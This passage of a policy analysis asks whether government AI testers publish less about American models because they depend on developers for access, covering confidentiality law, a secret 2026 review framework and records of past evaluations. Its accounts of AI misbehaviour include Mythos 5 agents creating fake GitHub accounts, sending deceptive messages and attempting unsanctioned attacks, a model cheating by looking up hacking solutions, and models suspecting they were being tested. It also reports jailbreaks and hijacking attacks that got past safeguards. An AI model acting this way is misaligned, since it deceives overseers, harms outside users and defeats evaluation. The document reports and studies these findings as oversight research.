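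These terms are less certain to apply to government testers. The Future of Life Institute names CAISI and UK AISI among OpenAI's evaluators, along with private groups such as METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, it names only UK AISI and Apollo Research, a private safety laboratory, so Anthropic's right of review probably covers at least one government tester. But the index describes each company's terms for evaluators in general, and a government could have negotiated fewer restrictions, or accepted tighter ones in exchange for access to more sensitive material.

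Evaluators that must seek approval before publishing may also still be able to publish. METR published its full report on GPT-5, although OpenAI's pre-release testers work under a non-disclosure agreement. A developer has more control over its own system card, the document it issues with a new model. OpenAI lets evaluators check the facts in its summary of their findings, but it has the final say over what the card includes.

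No announcement of the agreements mentions a notice period, a minimum term or a penalty for leaving. Everyone involved describes the arrangements as voluntary, including OpenAI in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). A developer could therefore probably leave, or stop sending new models without formally ending its agreement, though the agreements might contain an undisclosed commitment to stay or to keep providing models.

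### The law on information that companies supply

Even an agreement with no confidentiality clause would not leave CAISI free to publish everything it received. Federal law restricts what American officials may disclose about a business, and CAISI's staff are federal employees. (UK AISI works under British law, so none of the American rules below bind it.)

The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to reveal certain business information without legal authority. The Act covers trade secrets and information about a firm's "processes" and "operations" that an official learns at work, including through an examination. The penalty is a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and the employee also loses the job. An evaluator who published the design of Anthropic's classifiers without permission would risk these penalties.

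The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), by contrast, lets anyone request federal records. One of its nine exemptions, exemption 4, covers trade secrets and any commercial or financial information that the government obtained from an outside person or company and that is privileged or confidential. By itself, an exemption only permits an agency to withhold a record. But in *CNA Financial v. Donovan* (1987), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that the Trade Secrets Act covers at least as much as exemption 4, so an agency generally has to withhold exemption 4 material unless some other law authorises its release.

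The protection a company gets under exemption 4 has depended partly on whether it volunteered the information. The leading case is *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992). After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, nuclear plant operators founded an institute to study safety problems. The institute gave its reports to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on condition that the commission not share them without its consent. Critical Mass, a public-interest group, requested the reports under FOIA.

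Before *Critical Mass*, the appeals court applied the same test to all business information. To withhold information, an agency had to show that disclosure would either make such information harder to obtain in future or substantially harm the supplier's competitive position. In *Critical Mass*, the court kept that test for information that the government compels a company to provide. It adopted an easier test for volunteered information, which is confidential if the supplier would not customarily release it to the public.

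The court reasoned in part that a company that can refuse to share information may do so if it expects the information to become public. Critical Mass objected that the commission had the power to demand the reports. The court replied that FOIA did not require an agency to use its powers to maximize disclosure. The concern that companies may refuse to share applies even more strongly to CAISI, which has no power to demand a model.

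The Supreme Court widened the protection in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper wanted to know how much each store received in food stamps, and the stores' trade association argued that the figures were confidential. The Court ruled for the association and dropped the requirement to show substantial competitive harm. It held that information is confidential at least where its owner keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide whether the assurance is always necessary.

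A confidentiality clause in an access agreement would provide that assurance. The weights of an unreleased model, the scores from a company's filters and its list of known vulnerabilities would then have strong protection. After *Argus Leader*, it matters less whether a company volunteered its information or was required to provide it. A law that compelled developers to submit their models, as EU law can, would not automatically give FOIA requesters access to their files.

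### The tester's own findings

Exemption 4 covers only information the government obtained from someone else. If CAISI tests an American model on CAISI's own hacking tasks and the model solves 57% of them, CAISI has produced that figure itself, rather than received it from the developer. In *Bloomberg v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2010), the federal appeals court in New York applied this limit to records of the Federal Reserve's emergency loans to banks. It held that the Federal Reserve had generated the loan details by making the loans, so it could not withhold them as information obtained from the borrowers.

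The line is less clear when a finding would reveal something the company supplied. In *Gulf & Western Industries v. United States* (1979), the appeals court in Washington let the government withhold parts of its own audit of a military contractor because they contained the contractor's confidential information or would have allowed a reader to work it out. By the same logic, the design of a safeguard would still be confidential if CAISI described it in its own words. Explaining exactly how an attack got past two layers of filtering might disclose how the layers fit together, while giving an overall success rate probably would not.

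If testers publish a score before the developer announces the model, competitors learn that the model exists and roughly how good it is. After release, anyone with an account can estimate how good it is, so publishing the score reveals little more.

The Trade Secrets Act leaves more room for argument, because it mentions information an official obtains through an examination and doesn't require the company to have supplied it. A cautious government lawyer could advise that a model's weaknesses relate to its developer's "processes". No court appears to have ruled on AI test results. The better reading is that the Act protects the secrets inside the model, not every unfavourable fact about its behaviour. Otherwise CAISI could hardly have published scores for GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview beside those of GLM-5.2.

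None of this gives outsiders a right to see CAISI's results. Exemption 1 covers properly classified records. Exemption 5 allows an agency to withhold internal advice and drafts, which could include an unfinished evaluation, but doesn't forbid publishing them. If a finding is CAISI's own, unclassified and free of the developer's secrets, only a promise in the access agreement could legally stop CAISI from publishing it.

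Cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs), which federal laboratories use for joint research with companies and other outside organisations, complicate this division. The statute behind them forbids a laboratory to disclose its partner's confidential business information. It also allows the government to protect some of its own findings in the same way. If a result of the joint work would have counted as confidential had the partner supplied it, the laboratory "may provide appropriate protections against the dissemination of such information" for up to five years.

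NIST has used CRADAs for other AI work. Organisations signed them to join the AI safety consortium it set up in 2023, and CAISI has one with OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for testing models privately, according to NIST's *Announcement*. These are separate from the access agreements. The consortium's many members worked together on measurement and guidelines, and membership gave NIST no right to anyone's unreleased model. NIST called the 2024 access agreements memoranda of understanding and has not said whether the 2026 versions are CRADAs, so it is unclear whether the five-year protection applies to CAISI's test results.

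### The framework of August 2026

The White House added a second set of terms in the summer of 2026. In June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, directing officials to write a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable models before release. They finished it by the deadline at the start of August. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials went through the finished text with invited companies, and those present agreed to the arrangement, Fortune (2026) reported. The White House decided not to publish the framework.

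The framework was meant to set rules for government access during the 30 days before a model's release, including requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property, insider risk, permitted uses and nondisclosure. The law firm Jenner & Block's client note, *New AI Executive Order*, called such protections critical for developers who want to stop their models from spreading further, and listed public disclosure requests as one way that could happen. The order itself called for confidentiality, which is firmer evidence of it than anything in CAISI's announcements.

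People briefed on the text described some of it to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework applies only to closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, though it defines neither phrase clearly. It states that nothing in it restricts open models after release. During the review, the government would keep a model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and log who did. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form.

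If the report is accurate, the government has tied its secrecy rules to whether a model is closed, as the structural explanation would predict. The rules would not cover open-weight models, whether American or Chinese. But the reported details are mostly about preventing theft and leaks. For example, a rule that only six named officials may use a model would not stop them from publishing its scores a month later. The nondisclosure terms might, but nobody outside the process has been able to read them.

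CAISI's role in the framework is also uncertain. Various officials would carry out the review, with no single agency in charge, and the director of the National Security Agency would decide which models it covers. The benchmarks for that decision are classified. Axios noted that the order did not classify the framework itself. But an official defended keeping it private, saying the government need not share unclassified material with everyone.

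Some critics doubt that the framework is voluntary. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, calls it voluntary "in name only", and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, also calls it a de facto licensing system. If they are right, part of the structural explanation is weaker. A developer that cannot realistically refuse a review has little power to punish reviewers by withdrawing, so they would have little reason to stay quiet for fear of losing access, although the confidentiality terms would still bind them.

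### The lawsuit over the framework

The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against the abuse of government power, had filed a FOIA request on 7 August and sued on 1 September, asking for a preliminary injunction. The defendants were the Commerce and Treasury Departments and the White House offices of the National Cyber Director and of Science and Technology Policy. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's case that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release their products, without oversight from Congress or the public. The complaint described a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*.

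The first release came within two weeks. Officials had blacked out nearly everything of substance in its 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little beyond the names of two officials who had taken part in the discussions.

On 15 September Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four kinds of record: the framework, the documents that identify the "trusted partners" who receive early access to models, the legal authority for the scheme, and the terms on which AI companies take part in a clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE. The government answered on 30 October that it had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and would release none. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* noted that the government refused despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September.

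Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) goes through the government's index, which describes each withheld record without revealing its contents:

| Record | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI laboratories naming trusted partners, June to September 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

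To withhold the framework, the government cited national security, a 2015 law about sharing cybersecurity information, and the protection for presidential communications, internal deliberation and legal advice. It did not claim exemption 4, which would have meant arguing that the rules for testing American models are a company's confidential business information. The secrecy here was the government's own choice, which fits the national security and political explanations better than the structural one. The national security claim seems at odds with the official's remark in August, which implied that the framework was unclassified, but officials may have classified it later.

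The messages about trusted partners are closer to *Critical Mass*. The government says it derived the names from confidential customer lists it received for national security purposes. It therefore treats its own emails as protected where they reveal what companies told it, much as the court treated the audit in *Gulf & Western*.

Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on these claims by 6 November. If Protect Democracy wins, the first known text of the nondisclosure terms for pre-release testing would become public. The released records would not show what CAISI has promised the five developers, because none of the four kinds of record in the narrowed request includes CAISI's own agreements.

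## How the threat of losing access could soften criticism

CAISI might keep quiet about an unfavourable result for an American model, even if the law and its access agreement allowed it to publish, because it wants to test the developer's next model before release. This could happen without any threat from the developer, as long as CAISI believed that publishing would make the next invitation less likely. The court in *Critical Mass* took a similar worry seriously when it protected information that companies volunteer.

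### The choice as a formula

A simple formula, offered as an illustration with invented numbers, shows how large this worry must be before it changes what a tester does. The tester faces the same choice with every new model. It publishes an unfavourable finding if

b > c + pV

Here b is the value to the tester of publishing, and c is what the tester loses by breaching confidence, such as through a legal penalty. p is how much publishing raises the chance of losing access, and V is the present value of all the future access the tester could lose.

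Let a year's access be worth 1, and let the tester value each year at 0.8 times the year before (a discount factor of 0.8). Counting from next year,

V = 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 0.8 / (1 − 0.8) = 4

If b is 0.5 and c is 0.1, the tester publishes only if 0.5 is greater than 0.1 + 4p, which means p must be below 0.1. A one-in-ten risk of losing access is therefore enough to keep the tester from publishing a finding that it values at half a year's access.

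The threshold depends heavily on how much the tester cares about later years. With a discount factor of 0.9, V is 9 and the tester goes quiet when the risk reaches about 4%. If the factor is 0.5, V is 1 and the tester goes quiet only when the risk exceeds 40%.

The tester's decision also depends on how much access one developer controls. CAISI has five agreements. If they are worth 4 in total and each is worth the same, losing one removes 0.8 of that value, and the tester publishes unless the risk of that loss is above 50%. In practice, losing the agreement with OpenAI or Anthropic would be a bigger loss than the average, and other developers might then end their agreements too.

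For downloaded weights, p and c are zero, so the tester publishes whenever the finding has any value to the tester. Zero is a fair approximation because a developer that responded to a harsh report by keeping its next model closed would give up everyone who downloads its models in order to punish one tester.

Publishing is probably more valuable for open-weight models than for closed ones. If a tester privately reports a flaw in a closed model, the developer can fix it for every customer, which gives the tester much of what it wanted. People running downloaded copies of an open-weight model can protect themselves only if they hear about the flaw. So even a tester with no fear of losing access might publish more about open-weight models.

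### Whether a developer would really withdraw

p is the least certain number in the formula. A developer can retaliate only after the damaging report is out, so cutting off the tester helps only if it prevents or softens later reports. The developer would also lose the testing. CAISI and UK AISI found attacks that led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards, and a company that turned such testers away would be more likely to learn of the same weaknesses from criminals.

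Withdrawing a tester's access also attracts attention. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving it to UK AISI, and the Financial Times and several other outlets had reported the omission by 9 September. One of them, IBTimes UK, noted in the headline of *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) that the agency had caught the previous model using fake identities. A developer that cut off a critic should expect similar coverage, whatever its reasons.

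A developer could also punish a tester less openly by sending the model a week later than usual, leaving its filters on, or answering questions slowly. Outsiders would struggle to notice, and even the tester might not be sure it had happened. But the tester would lose less than V, so the punishment would have to be more likely before the tester kept quiet.

Governments can also restrict who uses a developer's models. In May 2026, people at leading AI companies said they were cooperating with the White House's testing effort, and the companies saw a need to work with the government "to avoid more draconian steps", according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The next month, the administration took such a step by temporarily barring foreign users from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK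 safety testing body*. The models returned around the start of July. Fable 5 had a new classifier that blocked the jailbreak that had prompted the export controls in over 99% of cases, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. By mid-July, the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*.

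CAISI does not control these powers, but a developer that shut it out would still have to deal with the government that does. UK AISI has much less leverage, because Britain could pass a law on testing but could not hold up an American company's release in the United States. CAISI should therefore be at less risk of losing access than UK AISI, and if fear of developers were the main thing keeping testers quiet, CAISI would be blunter about American models. UK AISI has been blunter so far, at least in its reports on Mythos 5, so something other than fear of developers probably restrains CAISI.

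### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

There appears to be no documented case of a developer ending or limiting a government tester's access because of what the tester published. The closest is Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1, whose timing looks suspicious.

UK AISI published its account of the July incident on 4 August. The agents' fake GitHub accounts and deceptive messages had broken GitHub's terms of service, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), and the institute had to help GitHub clean up and notify the users involved. Anthropic responded on 31 August with *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), in which it promised an in-depth analysis. The next day it launched Mythos 5.1, the first model it had released without going through UK AISI beforehand, according to Business Matters' *Anthropic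 did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026). In the same week the institute tested Astra, from OpenAI, whose model had fared better than Anthropic's in the August account.

The terms of the launch weaken the case that Anthropic was retaliating against UK AISI for its August findings. Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to a set of American organisations, which excluded all its foreign partners, not only UK AISI. It also said it was working with the US government to expand access to international partners as quickly as possible. Anthropic gave no reason for leaving out UK AISI in particular and did not connect the decision with the findings.

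Politico revealed on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Stan, and a British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day. A senior administration official gave two reasons for the request, the security of American systems and "because they're American companies", and said this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

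That last claim is hard to reconcile with UK AISI's test of Astra in early September. American agencies may have finished with Astra by then, or the policy may have been newer or less consistent than the official suggested. Even so, pressure from the US government explains the Mythos 5.1 decision better than a developer's anger at a critical report does. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the decision prompted fears in Britain that only the US government would end up reviewing frontier models.

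In the formula, p counts only the *added* risk that comes from publishing, so such a loss does not belong in it. If Washington may block access whatever UK AISI publishes, the institute cannot protect itself by keeping quiet. The danger instead lowers V, because future access is less certain, and this gives the tester less reason to hold back. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that a government ends access for good. The discount factor then falls from 0.8 to 0.64 and V from 4 to about 1.8, so the tester stays silent only if publishing adds a risk above 22%, compared with 10% before.

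The Trump administration dropped its request in October, which The Straits Times took as a sign of a softer stance on international AI safety work. On 23 October UK AISI released a second, longer report on the July incident, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested eight models, including Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had held back in September. They ran all eight with the cyber classifiers off and could read the models' full written reasoning. They worked closely with Anthropic, and the two organisations agreed that a small number of researchers at each could see the unredacted transcripts.

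The report was still severe. It found that Mythos 5 attempted the unsanctioned attacks more often than any other model it tested. Newer Anthropic models behaved much better, but Järviniemi and colleagues declined to attribute this to better alignment, since those models were also more likely to suspect that they were being tested. Anthropic would surely have preferred the more favorable interpretation, but UK AISI published its conclusion even though it had recently seen how easily access could stop.

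But it was easier to be candid in this case than in most. The July incident had affected real people outside the test and involved GitHub, so UK AISI could hardly have kept it secret. Anthropic had also disclosed three incidents of its own on 30 July, five days before the institute's first account, and clearly expected some bad publicity. A harsh finding known only to the tester and the developer would better show whether the threat of losing access softens criticism.

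### Unsolicited credit ratings

Credit rating agencies offer an older comparison, with decades of data. An agency such as Moody's or Standard & Poor's (S&P) grades how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Usually the borrower requests the rating, pays for it and gives the agency access to its books. But agencies also publish unsolicited ratings, which the borrower neither requests nor pays for, and which often rely only on public information. These made up about 10% of S&P's ratings between 2004 and 2011, according to *The Economics of Solicited and Unsolicited Credit Ratings* (Fulghieri, Strobl and Xia, 2013). Earlier studies of other samples put the share anywhere from a fifth to a half.

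A credit rating agency that depends on a borrower's fee is in roughly the same position as a tester that depends on a developer for access to its next model. When a rating is unsolicited, the borrower has no fee to withdraw, much as a developer can't withhold access to weights that testers have already downloaded. If dependence softens judgement, unsolicited ratings should be harsher than paid ones.

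Unsolicited credit ratings are lower on average than solicited ones, at least for companies. Gibert (2020), in *Solicited versus Unsolicited Ratings*, converted S&P's grades from 1996 to 2016 into a scale from 0 (default) to 21 (AAA). In the financial sector, unsolicited ratings were 2.8 points lower on average, which is close to the difference between BBB+, an investment grade, and BB+, the highest junk grade. For governments, unsolicited ratings have been 2.3 points higher than solicited ones since 2011, when S&P reclassified several government ratings to comply with European rules.

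These averages cannot show that agencies flatter paying borrowers, because the two groups of borrowers differ. A strong company has good reason to buy a rating to show lenders, while a weak one may prefer to have none. Economists call this self-selection, and it would lead even an honest agency to give lower grades to companies that had not asked for a rating. A competing explanation is that agencies punish borrowers that refuse to pay by giving them lower grades.

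One way to separate the two is to see what happens to the borrowers afterwards. If agencies mark non-payers down unfairly, those borrowers should turn out safer than others with the same grade. The results conflict:

- Gan, in a 2004 study that Fulghieri and colleagues summarise, found no significant difference in later performance and concluded in favour of self-selection.
- Bannier, Behr and Güttler, in *Rating opaque borrowers*, looked at defaults among borrowers outside the United States from 1996 to 2006. They could not fully reject self-selection for industrial firms or insurers. For banks, though, *Rating opaque borrowers* reports strong evidence that the agencies were too harsh, and more so for banks whose finances were hard to see into.
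- *Solicited and unsolicited credit ratings* found that companies with solicited ratings were more profitable and less indebted. Unsolicited ratings were still lower on average after a correction for selection and for some key financial ratios.
- Gibert found that companies with unsolicited ratings had worse stock performance than others with the same grade, which is the opposite of what unfair marking would produce.

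Fulghieri, Strobl and Xia built a mathematical model in which both accounts are partly true. A company has either a good project, which succeeds with a fixed probability, or a bad one, which always fails. If the company requests a rating, the agency learns which kind it has. Otherwise the agency finds out only some of the time. The agency then offers to sell the company a rating, and if the company declines, the agency may publish an unsolicited one. Investors cannot tell whether the agency is honest or willing to inflate grades for money, so they judge it by its ratings and by which projects fail.

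In the version with paid ratings only, every favourable rating costs the agency some credibility. Let m be investors' belief that the agency is honest, a the share of good projects, and s the chance that a dishonest agency gives a bad project a high rating. After the agency issues a high rating, investors' belief in its honesty becomes

m′ = ma / [ma + (1 − m)(a + (1 − a)s)]

If all three values start at 0.5, m′ is 0.4. The high rating makes the agency look slightly less honest, because a dishonest agency gives high ratings more often.

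When a rating agency can also publish unsolicited ratings, an unfavourable one helps its reputation, because investors see that it resisted the temptation to inflate. This makes the threat of a bad unsolicited rating believable, so companies with good projects pay more for a solicited one. In equilibrium, all of these companies buy a rating. The remaining unsolicited ratings are low because the other companies' projects are bad, not because the agency biases them downward.

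So the threat raises the fees even though the agency never has to carry it out against a good company. Outsiders who looked only for unfair ratings would find none and might conclude that there was no threat. The lack of documented retaliation against a government tester is similarly weak evidence, because it could mean either that developers wouldn't retaliate or that testers are already careful enough not to provoke them. The two cases differ in that the threat in the ratings market comes from the assessor, whereas in AI testing it would come from the company being tested.

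In at least one reported case, a rating agency seems to have carried out the threat. A former finance chief of Hannover Re, a German insurer, recalled a Moody's official telling him in 1998 that paying for a rating "could have a positive impact" on the grade. Hannover refused. Moody's issued an unsolicited rating one notch below S&P's and lowered it twice over the next two years. In March 2003 it cut its rating of Hannover's debt by three more notches, and the share price fell 10%. S&P and A.M. Best, both of which Hannover paid, kept their ratings high. The American Justice Department opened an antitrust investigation into Moody's unsolicited ratings in 1996 but dropped it three years later without taking action, according to Gibert.

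The reputational argument also applies to government testers. CAISI would gain credibility by publishing an unfavourable result about an American model, because people suspect it of going easy on American firms. It gains much less from criticising DeepSeek, since hardly anyone suspects it of going easy on Chinese firms. That credibility is part of b, and it gives CAISI a reason to publish the same results that the risk of losing access discourages it from publishing.

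CAISI's reports on Chinese models may be harsher partly because those models had worse safeguards, so comparing how negative the reports are would confuse the quality of the models with the candour of the tester. A fairer comparison would use the share of its findings that the tester published, whether favourable or unfavourable.

Rating agencies also sell something close to a pre-release test. A borrower can pay for a confidential preliminary rating and then decide whether to get a public one. Moody's charged €75,000 for this in 2001. In Gibert's model, the borrower's veto alone can create a gap between solicited and unsolicited ratings, even if the agency always tells the truth. Similarly, a developer with a right to approve publication could allow only flattering results to reach the public, even if all the results are accurate.

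### Database licences and the DeWitt clause

Database companies went further and wrote the restriction into their licences. In 1983 David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, and his colleagues Dina Bitton and Carolyn Turbyfill published speed tests of several database systems by name. Oracle's product did badly, and the company then added a licence term that forbade customers to publish benchmark results without its permission. Other database companies copied the term, which programmers call the DeWitt clause.

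Researchers comparing commercial databases often responded by leaving out the names. In a well-known 2009 comparison of systems for analysing large amounts of data, Andrew Pavlo, DeWitt and colleagues named the open-source program Hadoop and the commercial database Vertica. They called the third system, a major vendor's product, only "DBMS-X", presumably because of a clause of this kind.

The clause works through c, what a researcher loses by breaking a promise, even if the researcher has no fear of losing future access. It also applies to a product anyone can already buy, so the restriction comes from the contract, not from secrecy about an unreleased product. An open-source licence has no such term, so researchers could name Hadoop when publishing its results without asking anyone.

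The formula for government testers leaves out the option of publishing a finding without naming the model. Suppose this option carries no risk and is worth 0.2 to the tester, compared with 0.5 for publishing in full. The tester will then name the model only if 0.5 − 0.1 − 4p is greater than 0.2, which means a risk below 5%. Without the option, it would have published in full at any risk below 10%. The option therefore allows the tester to publish some findings it would otherwise have suppressed, but also gives it a reason to leave out names it would otherwise have printed.

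## What has been published about Chinese and American models

Since 2024 CAISI has published five evaluations of Chinese models and two of American ones, plus a short notice about flaws that its staff found in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems. Both evaluations of American models came out in the last weeks of 2024, when CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute. It has kept testing American models but has not published another evaluation devoted to one.

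### The published record

The table lists CAISI's publications about tests of particular models, with a score for each publication on the four features of candour. An unfavourable result is one that a customer would hold against the model, such as weak safeguards or a score below a rival's. High hacking scores count as neither favourable nor unfavourable, because they are evidence of both skill and danger.

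| Published | Subject | Named? | Figures? | Unfavourable results? | Time since release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2024 | Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (with UK AISI) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Four weeks |
| 18 December 2024 | OpenAI's o1 (with UK AISI) | Yes | Yes | A few | Two weeks |
| September 2025 | Notice on OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems | Developers named | No | Yes, without detail | Unclear |
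| 30 September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Six weeks (V3.1) to eight months (R1) |
| 12 December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Yes | Yes | Yes | Five weeks |
| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Yes | Yes | Yes | About a month at most |
| 17 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | A month |
| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3 (with UK AISI) | Yes | Yes | Yes | One week |

Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an essay on American policy towards Chinese models, also counts five evaluations of Chinese models. NIST's list of CAISI publications shows no other model evaluation up to June 2026, and the latest evaluation on NIST's list of AI updates, which runs to August, is of Kimi K3. ABC News reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research by 8 November.

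The evaluations of Chinese models do well on every feature except, in R1's case, speed. But the report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a closed American model that the testers received before its release, also does well on every feature. The evaluations divide more clearly by date than by type of access. Every evaluation up to December 2024 covers an American model, and every one from September 2025 onwards covers a Chinese model. American developers gave access voluntarily throughout, so the structural explanation can account for the change only if the renegotiated agreements have tighter terms or CAISI became more worried about losing access.

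CAISI has published more about American models than the table shows, because its reports on Chinese models include American scores for comparison. Most of the American models in these reports were already on sale, and most scored higher than the Chinese model under review.

CAISI has also published unflattering results about American models in its studies of testing methods. In January 2025 its staff described their attempts to hijack agents running on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time, and a new one the staff developed worked 81% of the time. A later study of cheating in tests found that GPT-5 had looked up hacking solutions online. Customers could already use both models when CAISI published, which fits the structural explanation that testers should speak more freely about models they can access the same way the public does.

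### The joint reports of 2024

The strongest evidence that testers given pre-release access can still publish is two joint reports by the American and British institutes. The institutes tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it on 22 October 2024, and o1 before OpenAI launched it on 5 December. They published the reports on 19 November and 18 December, according to the AI Security Institute.

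Each institute ran its own tests in biology, hacking, and software and AI development. In both the Claude and o1 reports, they compared the new model with named models from Anthropic and OpenAI. For Claude, they also tested the safeguards.

Claude solved 32.5% of a public set of 40 hacking challenges, while the best comparison model solved 35%. Publicly available jailbreaks got past Claude's built-in safeguards in most of the American institute's tests, and the model gave answers it should have refused. The institute said this was consistent with earlier research on other AI systems.

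The o1 report was more favorable. The model solved 45% of the same public hacking challenges, against 35% for the best comparison model, and it solved three cryptography problems that none of the others had. But it did worse than the best existing model on UK AISI's own hacking tasks, and it was roughly level with the other models on AI development. The published report did not include a test of o1's safeguards.

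Ten months later CAISI criticised DeepSeek for much the same weakness that the American institute had found in Claude. The two reports were about equally open about these failures but were presented very differently. NIST's headline for the DeepSeek evaluation announced "Shortcomings and Risks", while the title of the 2024 report named only the model and the type of test.

The developers may have had some influence on the 2024 reports. Anthropic generally reviews outside evaluators' reports before publication and may have done so here. Both reports also appeared after launch, too late to affect an announcement. But the institutes reported under their own names that safeguards against public jailbreaks were weak, the sort of finding that a tester worried about upsetting developers would leave out.

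### The September 2025 notice

CAISI's September 2025 notice disclosed much less, although the work behind it was more serious. OpenAI's own post, *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*, gives the details for its products.

According to OpenAI, CAISI's staff found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses the web and carries out tasks on a virtual computer. OpenAI's engineers at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because other layers of security blocked them. CAISI got through those layers by combining the flaws with a hijacking attack on the model. The combined attack worked about half the time and would have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

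Hijacked agents were also a central topic of the DeepSeek evaluation that CAISI published that same month. CAISI described DeepSeek's weakness in its own report but left OpenAI to describe ChatGPT Agent's.

The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI had repaired its product, whereas people running DeepSeek's weights still needed a warning. CAISI's reticence also concealed little in the end, because OpenAI chose to publish the 50% figure for ChatGPT Agent. If the company had left the figure out, readers of CAISI's notice would not have known how often the attack worked, or even what it could do.

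### What the figure of 40 evaluations can show

By 5 May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, as MeriTalk also reported. Five of the evaluations in the table were out by then, two of American models and three of Chinese ones. These figures don't establish that CAISI published only one evaluation in eight, or that nearly all the unpublished ones were of American models.

A little algebra shows how much that conclusion assumes. Suppose that CAISI completed exactly 40 evaluations, that each report in the table counts as one of them, and that *C* of the 40 were of Chinese models. The publication rates are then

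Chinese models: 3 / *C*

American models: 2 / (40 − *C*)

If 10 of CAISI's 40 evaluations were of Chinese models (*C* = 10), it published 30% of its Chinese evaluations and about 7% of its American ones. The two rates are equal when *C* is 24, so CAISI published a smaller share of its American evaluations if *C* is below 24. Counting the September 2025 notice as a third American publication lowers that threshold to 20.

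That many evaluations of Chinese models seem unlikely. The Just Security essay, whose author used to lead AI diplomacy at the State Department, calls the US government's testing of Chinese models "slow and sporadic". CAISI also had a steady supply of new American models through its agreements. On these assumptions, the publication rate was probably lower for American models than for Chinese ones.

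However, CAISI has not explained what it counts as one evaluation. It could be a model, a round of tests or a version of a safeguard. Anthropic sent testers several versions of its classifiers, which could count as one evaluation or as one per version. The 2025 DeepSeek report covers seven models. CAISI used results from 35 models to estimate V4 Pro's ability, so under a broad definition that report alone could account for most of the 40 evaluations.

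CAISI did not break the total down by country. The figure appeared in an announcement about American companies, directly after a description of the testing their agreements allow, so it may cover only American models. If so, CAISI had published two out of 40 evaluations of American models, or 5%, and the number of unpublished evaluations of Chinese models is unknown.

That number was above zero for much of 2025. According to the firsthand account in the Just Security essay, CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in January, but the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do with the results, which were left to "languish internally for months." R1's weights were public, so the delay came entirely from inside the US government. If officials could delay a report about R1 for months, developers may not be responsible for every missing report about an American model.

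### Kimi K3 and the unnamed American models

UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) allows a closer comparison, because the same testers wrote about Chinese and American models in the same document. They published it on 23 July, a week after Moonshot launched Kimi K3. On Moonshot's own benchmarks the model generally beat GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. In hacking it was well behind the American leaders:

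| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Full exploits on ExploitBench, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Steps completed in "The Last Ones", out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

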